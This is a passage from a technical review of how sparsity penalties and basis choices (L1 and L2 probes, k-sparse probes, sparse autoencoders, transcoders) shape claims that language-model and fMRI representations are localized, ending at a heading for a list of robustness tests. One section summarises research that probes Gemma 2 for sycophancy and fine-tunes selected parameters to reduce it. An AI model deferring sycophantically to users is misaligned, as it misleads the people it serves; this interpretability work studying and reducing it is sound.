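Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, report differences in sparsity between layers. They use a probe built from sine waves to study how models from the Llama, OLMo and Phi families represent the numbers from 0 to 999. The probe first computes features, each a weighted sum of all the hidden state's coordinates. Each feature has its own sine wave over the number range, with a learned frequency, phase and amplitude. To score a candidate number, the probe multiplies each feature by the height of its wave at that number and adds up the results.

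In most layers this probe recovers the number with more than 90 percent accuracy. Štefánik and colleagues conclude that the middle layers use a small set of waves, while the first and last layers spread the information over most of them. They base this on a plot of how many of the probe's input weights exceed 10⁻⁵.

The penalties encourage this kind of sparsity. The probe has an L1 penalty on the amplitudes and an L2 penalty on the input weights, with a strength of 10⁻³ or 10⁻². Once the L1 penalty has driven an amplitude to zero, that feature no longer affects the prediction, so nothing stops the L2 penalty from shrinking all of its input weights toward zero. The team added the L1 penalty because encouraging the probe to use few features improved accuracy on numbers outside the training set. That is a good reason to include it, but it means that a small number of active waves is partly a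 result of the training objective.

A difference between layers could still be real if every layer's probe had the same penalties. But activations may differ in scale between layers, which would change the effective strength of the L2 penalty. The direction of the difference is also unclear, because the plot's caption describes the first and last layers as sparser, whereas the text describes them as less sparse. In OLMo 7B and Phi 15B, the middle layers are also more distributed. Even a clear result would apply to waves rather than neurons, since a single wave can draw on every coordinate of the hidden state.

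### Which conclusions depended on the method

Claims about prediction mostly survived a change of method, while claims about the identity or number of neurons did not.

| Conclusion | Result of changing the method or model |
|---|---|
| Selected neurons predict part of speech better than random ones | Held for the L1, L2, probe-free and threshold rankings |
| These particular neurons carry part of speech | Changed: L2 sets overlapped with others by at most 29% |
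| L1 is closer to the consensus than L2 | Reversed in the last layers of RoBERTa and XLM-R |
| The probe-free ranking is best for interventions | Held in most cases in multilingual BERT, but not in XLM-R |
| Ten neurons can change number in CamemBERT's layer 2 | Held for all three rankings |
| Grammaticality is in about ten neurons | Undecided: the experimenters chose the number |
| The middle layers represent numbers sparsely | Undecided: no comparison without the L1 penalty |

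## The same problem in brain imaging

Neuroscientists trained classifiers on brain activity before anyone probed a language model. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) draws on that experience to advise researchers who study artificial networks. Much of the brain research uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and records the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity in each. A researcher trains a linear model, called a decoder, to predict from the voxels what a person is seeing or doing, then maps its weights onto the brain. A scan has tens of thousands of voxels, but an experiment may provide only a few hundred scans, and neighbouring voxels are highly correlated. The data therefore constrain the weights very little, and the map depends heavily on the regularization penalty.

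### Similar predictions from different maps

*Prediction and interpretation of distributed neural activity with sparse models* (Carroll, Cecchi and colleagues, 2008) used data from three people who played a virtual-reality game in a scanner. Each person's data covered about 34,000 voxels and two usable runs of 704 scans. The team trained elastic-net models on one run to predict 24 aspects of the experience over time, such as whether the player was hearing instructions. They scored each model by the correlation between its predictions and the true values in the other run.

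They compared L2 strengths of 0.1 and 2.0. Instead of fixing λ₁, they chose the number of voxels for each model that gave the best predictions on the other run, which averaged 296 at λ₂ = 2.0. Prediction scores were nearly the same at both strengths, but models with the stronger penalty usually included more voxels, in larger clusters, as expected from the elastic net's grouping effect.

The maps differed in which areas they included, as well as in size. In one person's model for hearing instructions, three of the seven main clusters at λ₂ = 0.1 overlapped with no cluster at λ₂ = 2.0. One was in the precuneus, an area that researchers often associate with working memory. Whether this person's map included that area therefore depended on a setting that hardly affected prediction.

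The selected voxels also changed between runs. The overlap between the two runs' models, calculated as for Fan and colleagues' neuron sets, averaged no more than 17 percent for any of the 24 aspects. For two models with 296 voxels each, a 17 percent overlap is about 86 shared voxels. Two random sets of that size would share two or three, so the selection was partly repeatable, but most of the voxels were different.

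Even the relationship between prediction scores and spread depended on how the team chose the number of voxels. Aspects whose models spread their weight more widely across the brain had lower prediction scores when every model had 300 voxels, but higher scores when each model had its own best number.

Random voxels predicted about as well as selected ones, especially in larger sets. Carroll and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the brain represents these experiences in a distributed way. But 300 random voxels out of 34,000 average one per cube about five voxels wide, so they sample most regions of the brain. If neighbouring voxels share a signal, a random set can pick it up even when it comes from only a few regions.

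*Holographic brain* tested for redundancy more directly by applying sparse regression repeatedly to find one predictive set of voxels after another. For pain, accuracy declined only gradually from set to set, with no clear boundary between relevant and irrelevant voxels. Finger tapping did not show this pattern. The results were preliminary, but the penalty alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the tasks, since the same method was used for both.

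Accuracy is a poor guide to which map to trust. *Model sparsity and brain pattern interpretation of classification models in neuroimaging* (Rasmussen et al., 2012) found a trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and the reproducibility of its maps. With either an L1 or an L2 penalty, choosing the penalty's strength by accuracy alone could produce maps that missed known parts of a brain network.

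### Simulated codes with a known answer

With real brains, nobody knows which voxels a decoder should select. In *Finding Distributed Needles in Neural Haystacks*, Cox and Rogers (2021) therefore began with a small artificial network in which they knew what each unit encoded. They trained it ten times from different starting weights to reproduce 72 patterns from two categories, A and B. Each trained network stood for one person, and each unit's activation plus random noise stood for one voxel.

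The networks encoded the category in two ways. Some input and output units had an independent code, in which each unit was slightly but reliably more active for one category. Some hidden units had a distributed code, in which their combined pattern of activity was similar for items of the same category, but a single unit's response varied arbitrarily from one network to the next. Other units carried no information about the category. Cox and Rogers also varied the layout, placing the informative hidden units side by side or scattering them among other units in four regions.

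They compared L1 and L2 decoders with two standard methods. One tests each voxel separately for a difference between categories. The other, searchlight analysis, trains a small classifier on each voxel and its neighbours. The last row of the table shows their own method.

| Method | Independent code | Distributed code | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate voxel tests | found | missed | – |
| Searchlight (best size) | about half found | almost all found if side by side, missed if scattered | – |
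| L2 decoder | not separated from other units | not separated from other units | 59.2% |
| L1 decoder | one unit found | two units found | 57.2% |
| SOS lasso | much of it found | almost all found in both layouts | 68.3% |

The L1 and L2 decoders did not differ significantly in accuracy, but their weights suggest opposite conclusions. The L1 decoder reliably selected only three units, all of them informative. The L2 decoder gave every unit some weight, and its largest weights fell on informative units no more often than chance. A researcher could have reported a highly localized code from the L1 decoder or a code involving every unit from the L2 decoder, and either report would have been wrong. However, both decoders were only slightly better than guessing, so the data constrained the weights less than usual and the penalty influenced them more. Probes on language models are often far more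 accurate.

### Penalties with built-in structure

The SOS (sparse-overlapping-sets) lasso is an example of structured sparsity, in which the penalty favours particular arrangements of nonzero weights. It places everyone's voxels in a common space, divides that space into overlapping sets of neighbours, and trains all the decoders together. For each set, the penalty is

(1 − γ) Σ|w| + γ √(Σw²),

and the total penalty adds this up over all sets. Suppose two voxels each have a weight of 1. If they are in the same set, the square-root term is √2, or about 1.41. If they are in different sets, it is 1 + 1 = 2. The penalty therefore favours weights in the same neighbourhood, whether they belong to one person or several. At γ = 0, it is an ordinary L1 penalty. Part of the SOS lasso's higher accuracy may come from training on all ten networks at once, since the L1 and L2 decoders each used data from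 only one.

Cox and Rogers then analysed fMRI data from ten people who had viewed images of 30 celebrities, 30 famous places and 30 objects. The L1 decoder distinguished faces from the other images with 88.6 percent accuracy and the SOS lasso with 86.8 percent, not a significant difference. They did not run an L2 decoder on these data. The L1 map showed a few areas toward the back of the brain that researchers already associated with faces and places. The SOS map covered parts of all four lobes.

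The L1 map may look localized partly because it shows only areas that the decoders selected in several people. An L1 decoder picks somewhat arbitrarily among correlated voxels, so its choices in different people may not overlap, whereas the SOS penalty encourages overlap. The number of selected voxels was more stable than their location, with the most accurate SOS models selecting roughly 200 to 400 voxels per person across a wide range of γ.

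Cox and Rogers checked whether the additional areas carried real information by retraining the decoders on parts of the brain. SOS decoders reached 83 percent accuracy when trained within the established face and place areas and 87 percent when trained outside them. On the frontal and parietal lobes alone, the SOS decoder reached 85.5 percent and the L1 decoder 82.2 percent, although the L1 map of the whole brain had shown nothing there. When they trained SOS decoders to recognize places instead, the map was localized, so the SOS penalty does not always produce a widespread map.

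These checks are good evidence that information about the images extends well beyond the areas in the L1 map. Cox and Rogers describe the code as distributed, but separate parts of the brain each support accurate prediction, which suggests redundancy between regions. The results do not show that all these regions help to perceive faces. The faces belonged to celebrities, so some regions may have responded to knowledge of the person or feelings about them.

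Other structured penalties make different assumptions. Total variation and the fused lasso penalize differences between neighbouring weights, which favours smooth patches. *Sparsity Is Better with Stability* cites a clinical study in which such penalties gave more coherent maps and better classification than the lasso, ridge or elastic net. *Representational similarity learning reveals a graded multidimensional semantic space* states the assumptions behind its penalty, including that few measurements carry the signal and that those few are redundant. A map made with such a penalty may be more accurate if the assumptions hold, but the map's resemblance to the assumptions is only weak evidence that they are true.

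### Weights that cancel noise

A decoder can also give a large weight to a voxel that carries no signal. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains this with two measurement channels. Channel 1 records the signal of interest, s, plus noise, d, such as a heartbeat, so x₁ = s + d. Channel 2 records only the noise, so x₂ = d. The best weights are 1 and −1, because x₁ − x₂ = s recovers the signal exactly. Channel 2's weight is therefore as large in magnitude as channel 1's, although channel 2 contains none of the signal.

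The general formula in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) shows that the weight on the noise channel can be any size, depending on the channel's scale. Multiplying the weight by the channel's standard deviation corrects for scale, but the result is still far from zero.

Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights into an activation pattern, which describes how strongly each channel reflects the decoder's output. For a decoder with output z, the entry for channel i is

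aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, z) / Var(z).

For several outputs, the formula is A = Σₓ W Σ_z⁻¹, where W holds the weights, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the channels and Σ_z that of the outputs. In the example, z equals s. If s has variance 1 and is independent of d, the covariance with z is 1 for channel 1 and 0 for channel 2. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in channel 1 alone.

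Penalties do not solve the problem. The table shows the results of applying the squared-error losses from the toy layers to the two channels, where s and d each have variance 1. The last column is channel 2's entry in the activation pattern divided by channel 1's.

| Decoder | Weight, channel 1 | Weight, channel 2 | R² | Relative pattern, channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | −1 | 1.00 | 0 |
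| L1, λ = 0.1 | 0.90 | −0.85 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| L1, λ = 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| L2, λ = 0.1 | 0.84 | −0.76 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| L2, λ = 1 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The L1 decoder drops the noise channel only when the penalty is strong enough to reduce R² to 0.44. Its output then contains so much noise that channel 2 reappears in the activation pattern. Haufe and colleagues say more generally that sparse weights do not imply a sparse pattern, and that a pattern is only as good as the decoder's estimate of the signal.

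They also simulated 64 channels in a square grid, with a signal in two corners and a stronger source of noise that overlapped it in one of them. The correlation between a decoder's weights and the true pattern of the signal was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with L1 and 0.76 with L2. Converting the weights to activation patterns raised the correlation to between 0.96 and 0.99 for all three. The decoders consistently gave large weights to a corner that contained only noise, so a channel can get a large weight in every repetition without containing any signal.

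For an unpenalized least-squares decoder, the activation pattern is proportional to each channel's covariance with the label. With two classes, that covariance is proportional to the difference between the channel's class averages. Antverg and Belinkov's probe-free ranking orders neurons by the same difference, so besides being simple, it has the advantage of ignoring neurons that only cancel noise.

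An activation pattern still does not measure how many neurons a property needs. It depends on the weights only through the probe's output. This helps in the toy layer of ten copies, where every copy gets the same value whichever one an L1 probe selects. But in the layer with one exact carrier and 99 noisy neurons, an unpenalized probe outputs s, and every neuron has a covariance of 1 with s, so the pattern gives all 100 neurons the same value even though the carrier alone is enough for perfect prediction.

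### What carries over to artificial networks

Probes of text features can also have noise-cancelling weights, because one property of a text can act as noise for another. For example, the neuron described earlier rises by 2 for plural nouns and by 1 for capitalized ones. If a second neuron is 1 for capitalized nouns and 0 for others, subtracting it from the first leaves a value that depends only on number. A probe for number will then give both neurons weights of the same size, even if capitalization is unrelated to number.

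Measurement noise is mostly absent when probing neural networks, because researchers can read the activations exactly. They can also often collect far more examples than a scanner could provide. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) points out that a decoder cannot cancel noise that is independent in every channel. It can only average over channels, and the noise has the same effect as L2 regularization. With squared error, independent noise of variance v adds v times the sum of squared weights to the expected loss. Unlike a probe on exact activations, an fMRI decoder therefore has something like an L2 penalty even when the researcher sets none, and this favours widespread maps.

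Spatial smoothness has no obvious counterpart in a language model either. Neighbouring voxels tend to behave alike, but units 5 and 6 of an MLP layer have no special relationship, since reordering the units along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes. A structured penalty for a language model would need some other grouping, such as by layer. Voxels are also much coarser than artificial neurons. As *Fear conditioning prompts sparser representations of conditioned threat in primary visual cortex* notes, fMRI cannot resolve single cells, so a map with few voxels may still involve very many biological neurons.

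The greatest advantage of artificial networks is that researchers can change any unit and rerun the network on the same input. Ivanova and colleagues note that interventions on brains are typically less precise. Precise interventions matter for noise-cancelling neurons because the network may perform the same subtraction as the probe. If later layers choose between "is" and "are" by subtracting the capital-letter neuron's activation, changing that neuron can change the verb, even though its entry in the activation pattern for number is zero. Ivanova and colleagues add that even an intervention may not reveal where the processing happens. Removing part-of-speech information from an early layer will harm performance even if the network processes that information several layers later.

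## Capping the number of neurons, and what it says about single-concept neurons

A researcher can also limit the number of neurons in a probe directly. A k-sparse probe minimizes prediction error with at most k nonzero weights. Unlike an L1 penalty, this limit doesn't depend on the size of the weights, so dividing a neuron's activations by ten doesn't make that neuron harder to select. The researcher chooses k instead of λ, and usually trains probes at several values of k to see how accuracy changes with the number of neurons.

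The hard part is finding the best k neurons. The 768 coordinates of BERT's hidden state form about 295,000 pairs and 2 × 10²² sets of ten. Nobody can train a probe on every set, so every practical method approximates the search, and the approximation affects which neurons it selects.

### Mean difference, thresholding and exact search

Gurnee and colleagues compared several methods for choosing k MLP units. Mean difference takes the top k units in Antverg and Belinkov's probe-free ranking, which compares class averages. Iterative thresholding trains a probe on many units, keeps those with the largest weights, trains a new probe on them, and repeats this until only k remain. Exact search keeps a lower bound on the error of every possible set of k units. It tests the set with the lowest bound, uses the result to tighten the bounds, and stops when no other set can beat the best one found.

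The earlier example of a mixed neuron shows how these methods can disagree. The target is x₁ + x₂, and neuron 3 is 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ plus noise. The table assumes unlimited data and no penalty, and uses covariance with the target in place of mean difference. It also includes greedy selection, which starts with the best single neuron and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit.

| Method | Selected at k = 1 | R² | Selected at k = 2 | R² |
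|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 3 | 0.72 | 3 and 1 (or 2) | 0.78 |
| Greedy selection | 3 | 0.72 | 3 and 1 (or 2) | 0.78 |
| Iterative thresholding | 1 (or 2) | 0.50 | 1 and 2 | 1.00 |
| Exact search | 3 | 0.72 | 1 and 2 | 1.00 |

The mixed neuron is the best single neuron, but it is not in the best pair. Greedy selection chooses the mixed neuron first and never drops it, and therefore misses the best pair. Thresholding misses the best single neuron because it discards the mixed neuron before reaching k = 1. Even with a perfect search, which neuron counts as "the neuron for this property" can depend on k.

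Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern. They measured performance with the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct and recall R is the share of positive examples it finds. The scores below are averages over models and properties, using the best layer for each.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
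| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Largest weights in an L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |
| Random units | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |

Among the selection methods, using the L1 probe's weights works worst for choosing a single unit but best for choosing a set of eight. Exact search does not perform best, partly because the team gave it only the 50 units with the largest mean differences and stopped it after a minute. It also minimized a different loss, with an L2 penalty that often had to be fairly strong for the search to finish in time.

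Capping the number of neurons does not remove the penalty. Iterative thresholding, for example, uses an elastic net at each step. The other methods also considered only the 1,024 units with the largest mean differences in each layer, so a unit that only cancels noise was unlikely to be selected.

### Greedy selection without retraining

Greedy selection is slow if every candidate set needs a new probe. Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 coordinates this way means training 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probes. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) compares methods that train one probe and reuse it for every candidate set.

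The Gaussian probe, which Antverg and Belinkov also tested, describes each class's activations by their means and covariances and uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each class. Any subset of jointly Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so one can evaluate a set of neurons by deleting the other neurons' entries from the means and covariances. The method works less well when activations are not Gaussian.

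The latent-variable probe is a linear probe trained on a different random subset of neurons at each step, with the rest set to zero. It learns weights that work reasonably well for many subsets, and it learns which neurons to include more often. The conditional Poisson version first draws the size of the subset and then its members. An ordinary linear probe masked after training is the special case in which every training subset contains all the neurons.

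Stańczak and colleagues evaluated these probes on random subsets of multilingual BERT's hidden state, for 29 combinations of language and grammatical attribute. The scores below estimate the fraction of uncertainty about the label that each probe removes. A negative score means the probe's probabilities were worse than using the frequency of each label.

| Probe | 10 neurons | 50 | 100 | 250 | 768 |
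|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Linear, masked after training | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian | −0.15 | −1.20 | −3.97 | −61.70 | −1,067.08 |

The conditional Poisson probe extracts some information about these attributes from 50 random neurons, and retraining extracts more, although the masked linear probe's results alone would suggest that well over 100 neurons are needed. On six of the combinations, the average score for 50 neurons was 0.21 with the conditional Poisson probe and 0.36 with retraining. The Gaussian probe's low scores come from overconfidence, since it often classified more examples correctly than the latent-variable probes did.

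All the linear probes in this comparison had an elastic-net penalty with L1 and L2 strengths of 10⁻⁵. Stańczak and colleagues conclude that gender is more dispersed in Russian and Polish than in Arabic and Portuguese, because the score rises more slowly as neurons are added. But the Russian and Polish data have three genders and the Arabic and Portuguese data have two, so the slower rise may only reflect the harder task of choosing among more labels.

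### Shared neurons in early layers, dedicated neurons in middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues applied k-sparse probes to seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards. The probed properties fell into ten groups, including parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people.

For the early layers, the team chose 21 two-word phrases whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each phrase, they collected 2,000 snippets that ended with it and 8,000 that ended with a word pair containing only one of its words. Many single neurons distinguished the phrase from the other pairs almost perfectly. But on a much larger sample of text, the same neurons were active on a wide range of unrelated phrases.

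A few of these polysemantic units together can still identify a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found three units in one layer that all respond to "social security" but share few other phrases. Adding their activations separated "social security" from nearly every other word combination in the sample. This is an example of superposition, which suits phrases well because two different two-word phrases cannot end at the same token.

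Some neurons in the middle layers seem to have a single role. The team averaged activations over whole passages and looked for neurons that indicate a passage's language, programming language or source. They found neurons that were active almost only in French text, in Go code, or in US patents. One was active on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages.

They also set such units to zero and measured how well the model predicted the next token. Zeroing the French unit in the 70-million-parameter model raised its loss on French text by 8 percent but hardly changed its loss on other text, so the model uses this unit mainly for French. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the loss on French text rose by only 0.2 percent, perhaps because other units partly serve the same function.

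On average, probes needed fewer neurons per property in larger models, but this did not hold for every property. A small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though each neuron is more specific.

Some properties could not be probed well with a small set of neurons. When the team probed for false statements, accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,000 neurons, where it reached 90 percent.

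### What an accurate single neuron does not show

Gurnee and colleagues write that the context neurons appear to be monosemantic but that this is extremely difficult to prove. The French neuron is also active on French names in English text, so whether it has one meaning depends on what counts as French. A neuron may also respond to something so rare that even a large sample of text misses it.

High accuracy at k = 1 is weak evidence of monosemanticity because a probing dataset contains few of the inputs that could reveal a second meaning. Suppose one token in 100,000 of ordinary text completes the phrase "social security", and a neuron is active on 95 percent of those tokens and 0.1 percent of all others. At the same rates, in a probing dataset of 2,000 positive and 8,000 negative examples, the neuron would be active on 1,900 positives and 8 negatives, a precision of 99.6 percent. In ordinary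 text, its precision would be below 1 percent.

It is therefore better to measure precision on broad text, where the property occurs at its natural frequency, and to check what else activates the neuron. One neuron found by probing for research paper titles had an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest came from section headings. This neuron may still have a single meaning that is broader than the probe's label.

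Someone who examines only a neuron's strongest activations can miss most of what it responds to. In a sample of 300 million tokens, one neuron in the smallest model responded to many different phrases. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of that neuron's 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Finding one accurate neuron also does not show that other neurons don't encode the property. On the phrase tasks, between one and five neurons usually stood out, but even the fiftieth-best neuron in a layer was still quite accurate. A k-sparse probe can miss duplicates because they add nothing to its accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the selected neurons and searching again to find the rest.

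Low accuracy at k = 1 is equally ambiguous. Suppose a model has separate neurons for five sports, and athletes from these sports appear equally often. Each neuron can identify at most a fifth of the athletes, but the five together can identify them all. Each neuron has a clear meaning, yet the rise in accuracy from k = 1 to k = 5 looks like evidence of a distributed code. Checking which neurons are active at the same time helps distinguish the two cases, because only one of the five sport neurons should respond to any given athlete.

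### Changing the axes

The counts so far are also based on the assumption that the network's neurons are the right units. A sparse autoencoder replaces them with learned features. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature activations, most of them zero, and its decoder reconstructs the vector by adding up one learned direction for each active feature. Training minimizes reconstruction error and either penalizes feature activity or allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once. A transcoder has the same structure but predicts an MLP's output from its input.

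A probe on these features depends on two sparsity assumptions, one in training the features and one in the probe. The number of features it uses can differ from the number of neurons involved, because each feature's direction can involve every neuron in the layer.

Theory suggests that learned features should help. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a network that represents a million concepts, with 100 present at a time. Ignoring constant factors, recovering the concepts takes about 920 dimensions with a suitable nonlinear method but about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical hidden state has around 4,000 dimensions. A linear probe on neurons may therefore miss concepts that a good set of sparse features would reveal.

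#### Probing on autoencoder features

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly using the hidden state of Gemma 2 9B at the last token. For the autoencoder probes, they chose 16 or 128 features by mean difference and trained an L1 probe on them. They compared these with classifiers trained on the raw hidden state, including an L2 probe and several nonlinear classifiers.

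For each task, they selected the method with the best validation score. This was an autoencoder probe on 14 tasks, but including autoencoder probes slightly lowered the average test score. The autoencoder probes also did not help on average with little data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. Since they used L1 and the linear probe on the hidden state used L2, the comparison changes both the penalty and the basis (the set of axes).

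An apparent advantage of autoencoder features can also come from giving their probe access to more tokens. When the team took each feature's maximum over all tokens instead of its value at the last one, the autoencoder probe won on 20 percent of tasks, up from 2 percent. That share fell to 9 percent once the probe on the hidden state could also use all tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of conflicting results in this area, calls for comparisons that keep the model, layer, data and tuning effort the same.

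Kantamneni and colleagues also found single features that predicted a label through a spurious correlation. They measured each feature's performance by AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. One feature reached an AUC of 0.82 at distinguishing AI-written from human text, but it was active mainly on punctuation. It predicted the label because the AI-written texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop.

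Another feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French. It did not activate at all on the French phrase, so it represents something narrower than the concept of a living room. Learned features are therefore not necessarily monosemantic in the sense a researcher has in mind, and accuracy alone does not reveal the mismatch.

#### Neurons against transcoders

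Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used the same L1 probe on MLP units and transcoder features for the 113 tasks. They counted each MLP unit as two features, one for positive and one for negative activations. The table gives the average AUC for four of the nine pairings of model and transcoder.

| Model | Neurons, k = 1 | Transcoder, k = 1 | Neurons, k = 16 | Transcoder, k = 16 |
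|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.921 | 0.900 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.913 | 0.882 |

Neurons did better in all nine pairings at every k. A second table in the paper shows a smaller lead for some models, down to 0.011 for Llama 3.1 8B. The main text describes the neurons as sparsified, keeping only the largest activations for each token, but that table's caption describes them as dense.

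The results at k = 1 do not depend on the probe's penalty. With a single neuron, AUC depends only on how the neuron's activation ranks the examples, and shrinking the weight does not change that ranking unless the weight reaches zero. The results still depend on how the neuron is chosen, here by mean difference, which favours neurons with large values.

The exceptions were tasks of detecting two-word phrases, so Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 more phrases. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average AUC of 0.891 and the best transcoder feature 0.988. With eight neurons, the AUC rose to 0.991. In a large sample of text, the single strongest activation fell on the target phrase for 76 percent of the selected transcoder features and for none of the selected neurons. Neurons can therefore detect a phrase very accurately together without any one of them being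 dedicated to it.

This advantage depends on how researchers train the transcoder. Two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B had similar AUCs on the phrases, but the strongest activation matched the phrase for 22 percent of the selected features in one and 3 percent in the other. The network's architecture also matters. Gemma 4 26B contains many small MLPs and uses only a few of them for each token. Of the neurons selected from these MLPs, 20 percent passed the test.

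### Sycophancy and the shape of the weights

In *A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026), how localized sycophancy, a model's tendency to defer to its user, appears to be depends on the choice of basis. The team trained linear probes to recognize sycophantic answers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The weights of probes on the raw hidden state clustered around zero with no outliers. The weights of probes on autoencoder features were also mostly near zero, but a few were very large.

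A spiky weight distribution is unsurprising with autoencoder features because most of them are inactive on most texts, so training barely changes their weights. The flat distribution on the hidden state could also come from a single clear direction for sycophancy, since a direction that doesn't line up with any coordinate has many small weights.

The paper reports isolating the 3 percent of MLP neurons most predictive of sycophancy. The team used the autoencoder's decoder to convert the feature weights into one weight per coordinate, then kept the largest weights until they made up 20 percent of the total. Reaching that cut-off would take 20 percent of the coordinates if the weights were equal, and about 7 percent if they were normally distributed. The weights are therefore fairly concentrated, but the 3 percent figure depends on the 20 percent cut-off. The converted weights have the shape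 of the MLP's input, so these "neurons" are coordinates of that vector, not units inside the MLP.

The conversion may itself create outliers. A coordinate's converted weight is the sum, over all features, of the feature's weight times that coordinate's entry in the feature's direction. A coordinate with large entries in many directions could therefore be an outlier for almost any property. Repeating the procedure with an unrelated label would show whether the same coordinates are outliers again.

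O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned only the parameters connected to the selected coordinates. On two tests with the 2B model, sycophantic choices fell from about 90 percent to 50 percent, which is chance level. They fell almost as far, to 50 and 54 percent, when the coordinates were selected with the probe on the raw hidden state instead. On a third test, about politics, sycophancy rose from 50 percent to 80 percent with the autoencoder's selection and to 86 percent with the raw-state probe's selection. The spiky weights therefore gave only a slightly better choice of coordinates, and the baselines did not include a random selection.

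### Claims that hold in more than one basis

Transcoders, as well as sparse probes, provide evidence that some MLP units are natural units of analysis. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that closely match a single MLP unit in both the inputs they respond to and their effect on the output. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, such features made up 9 percent of the features in one transcoder but 64 percent of all feature activations. Transcoder training does not favour individual units, so these matches are not built into the method.

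The matches also recur when training starts from different random weights. In two transcoders with about 260,000 features each, about 20,400 features in one had a close counterpart in the other, and 12,600 of these matched a single unit. Most of the remaining features differed between the two runs, so a claim that a property is localized in one of these features may not hold after retraining.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained them on artificial data with known features. The directions a standard autoencoder learned had an average similarity to the true ones of 0.98 (1 is a perfect match) when there were 3,072 true features, but only 0.37 when there were about 12,000. Agreement between training runs correlated strongly with accuracy, so training an autoencoder several times and comparing the results is a useful check on real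 models, where the true features are unknown. Barin-Pacela and colleagues likewise think autoencoders perform poorly mainly because they learn the wrong directions, which suggests that better training could still make learned features more useful than neurons.

A unit that matches a transcoder feature may still be polysemantic, because a transcoder may copy a polysemantic unit that is useful for predicting the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested meaning separately by giving a language model ten text excerpts that activate one neuron and ten that activate another, then asking which neuron a further excerpt belonged to. The model did about as well for neurons as for transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse for neurons when they came from the whole range of activations.

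Evidence that does not depend on a probe's penalty therefore supports the claim that many MLP units have a single recognizable meaning when they are most active. Many of these units also respond to other concepts at weaker activations. The claim is doubtful in early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found mostly polysemantic units with their probes and where few transcoder features match a single unit.

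## Tests that separate a finding from a product of the penalty

Seven tests help show whether a localization claim reflects the network or the penalty. The first six need only stored activations and labels. The seventh requires rerunning the network and is easier to interpret after the other six.

Cavus and colleagues propose a five-step protocol as a minimum standard for claims that a few neurons carry a behaviour. It covers all of these tests except the first and the fifth. The Jaccard overlap in the table is the measure Fan and colleagues use, the number of neurons shared by two sets divided by the number in either set.

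| Step | Procedure | Result that raises a concern | Test below |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Find each selected neuron's strongest correlation with any unselected neuron | More than about 30% of selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value | 3 |
| D2 | Refit on at least five bootstrap samples (drawn with replacement) and average the Jaccard overlap between selected sets | Below 0.7 | 4 |
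| D3 | Fit an L2 probe, take as many of its top neurons as the L1 probe selected, and find the share in both sets | Below 50% | 2 |
| D4 | Multiply the selected neurons' activations by 0, 1 and 2, and do the same to random neurons from the same layers | No numerical threshold | 7 |
| D5 | Repeat the selection on other datasets and models and compute the Jaccard overlap | At or near zero | 6 |

Cavus and colleagues call the thresholds "empirical guidelines" and recommend a systematic study to develop better ones.

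The toy layers are useful for checking the tests because the right answer is clear. Three appeared earlier: ten copies of the signal, one exact carrier with 99 noisy neurons, and the 99 noisy neurons alone. In a fourth, the lone carrier, one neuron equals the signal, and the other 99 have variance 1 and are unrelated to it. This is the clearest case of localization because only one neuron has any information about the signal.

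### Test 1: accuracy against number of neurons

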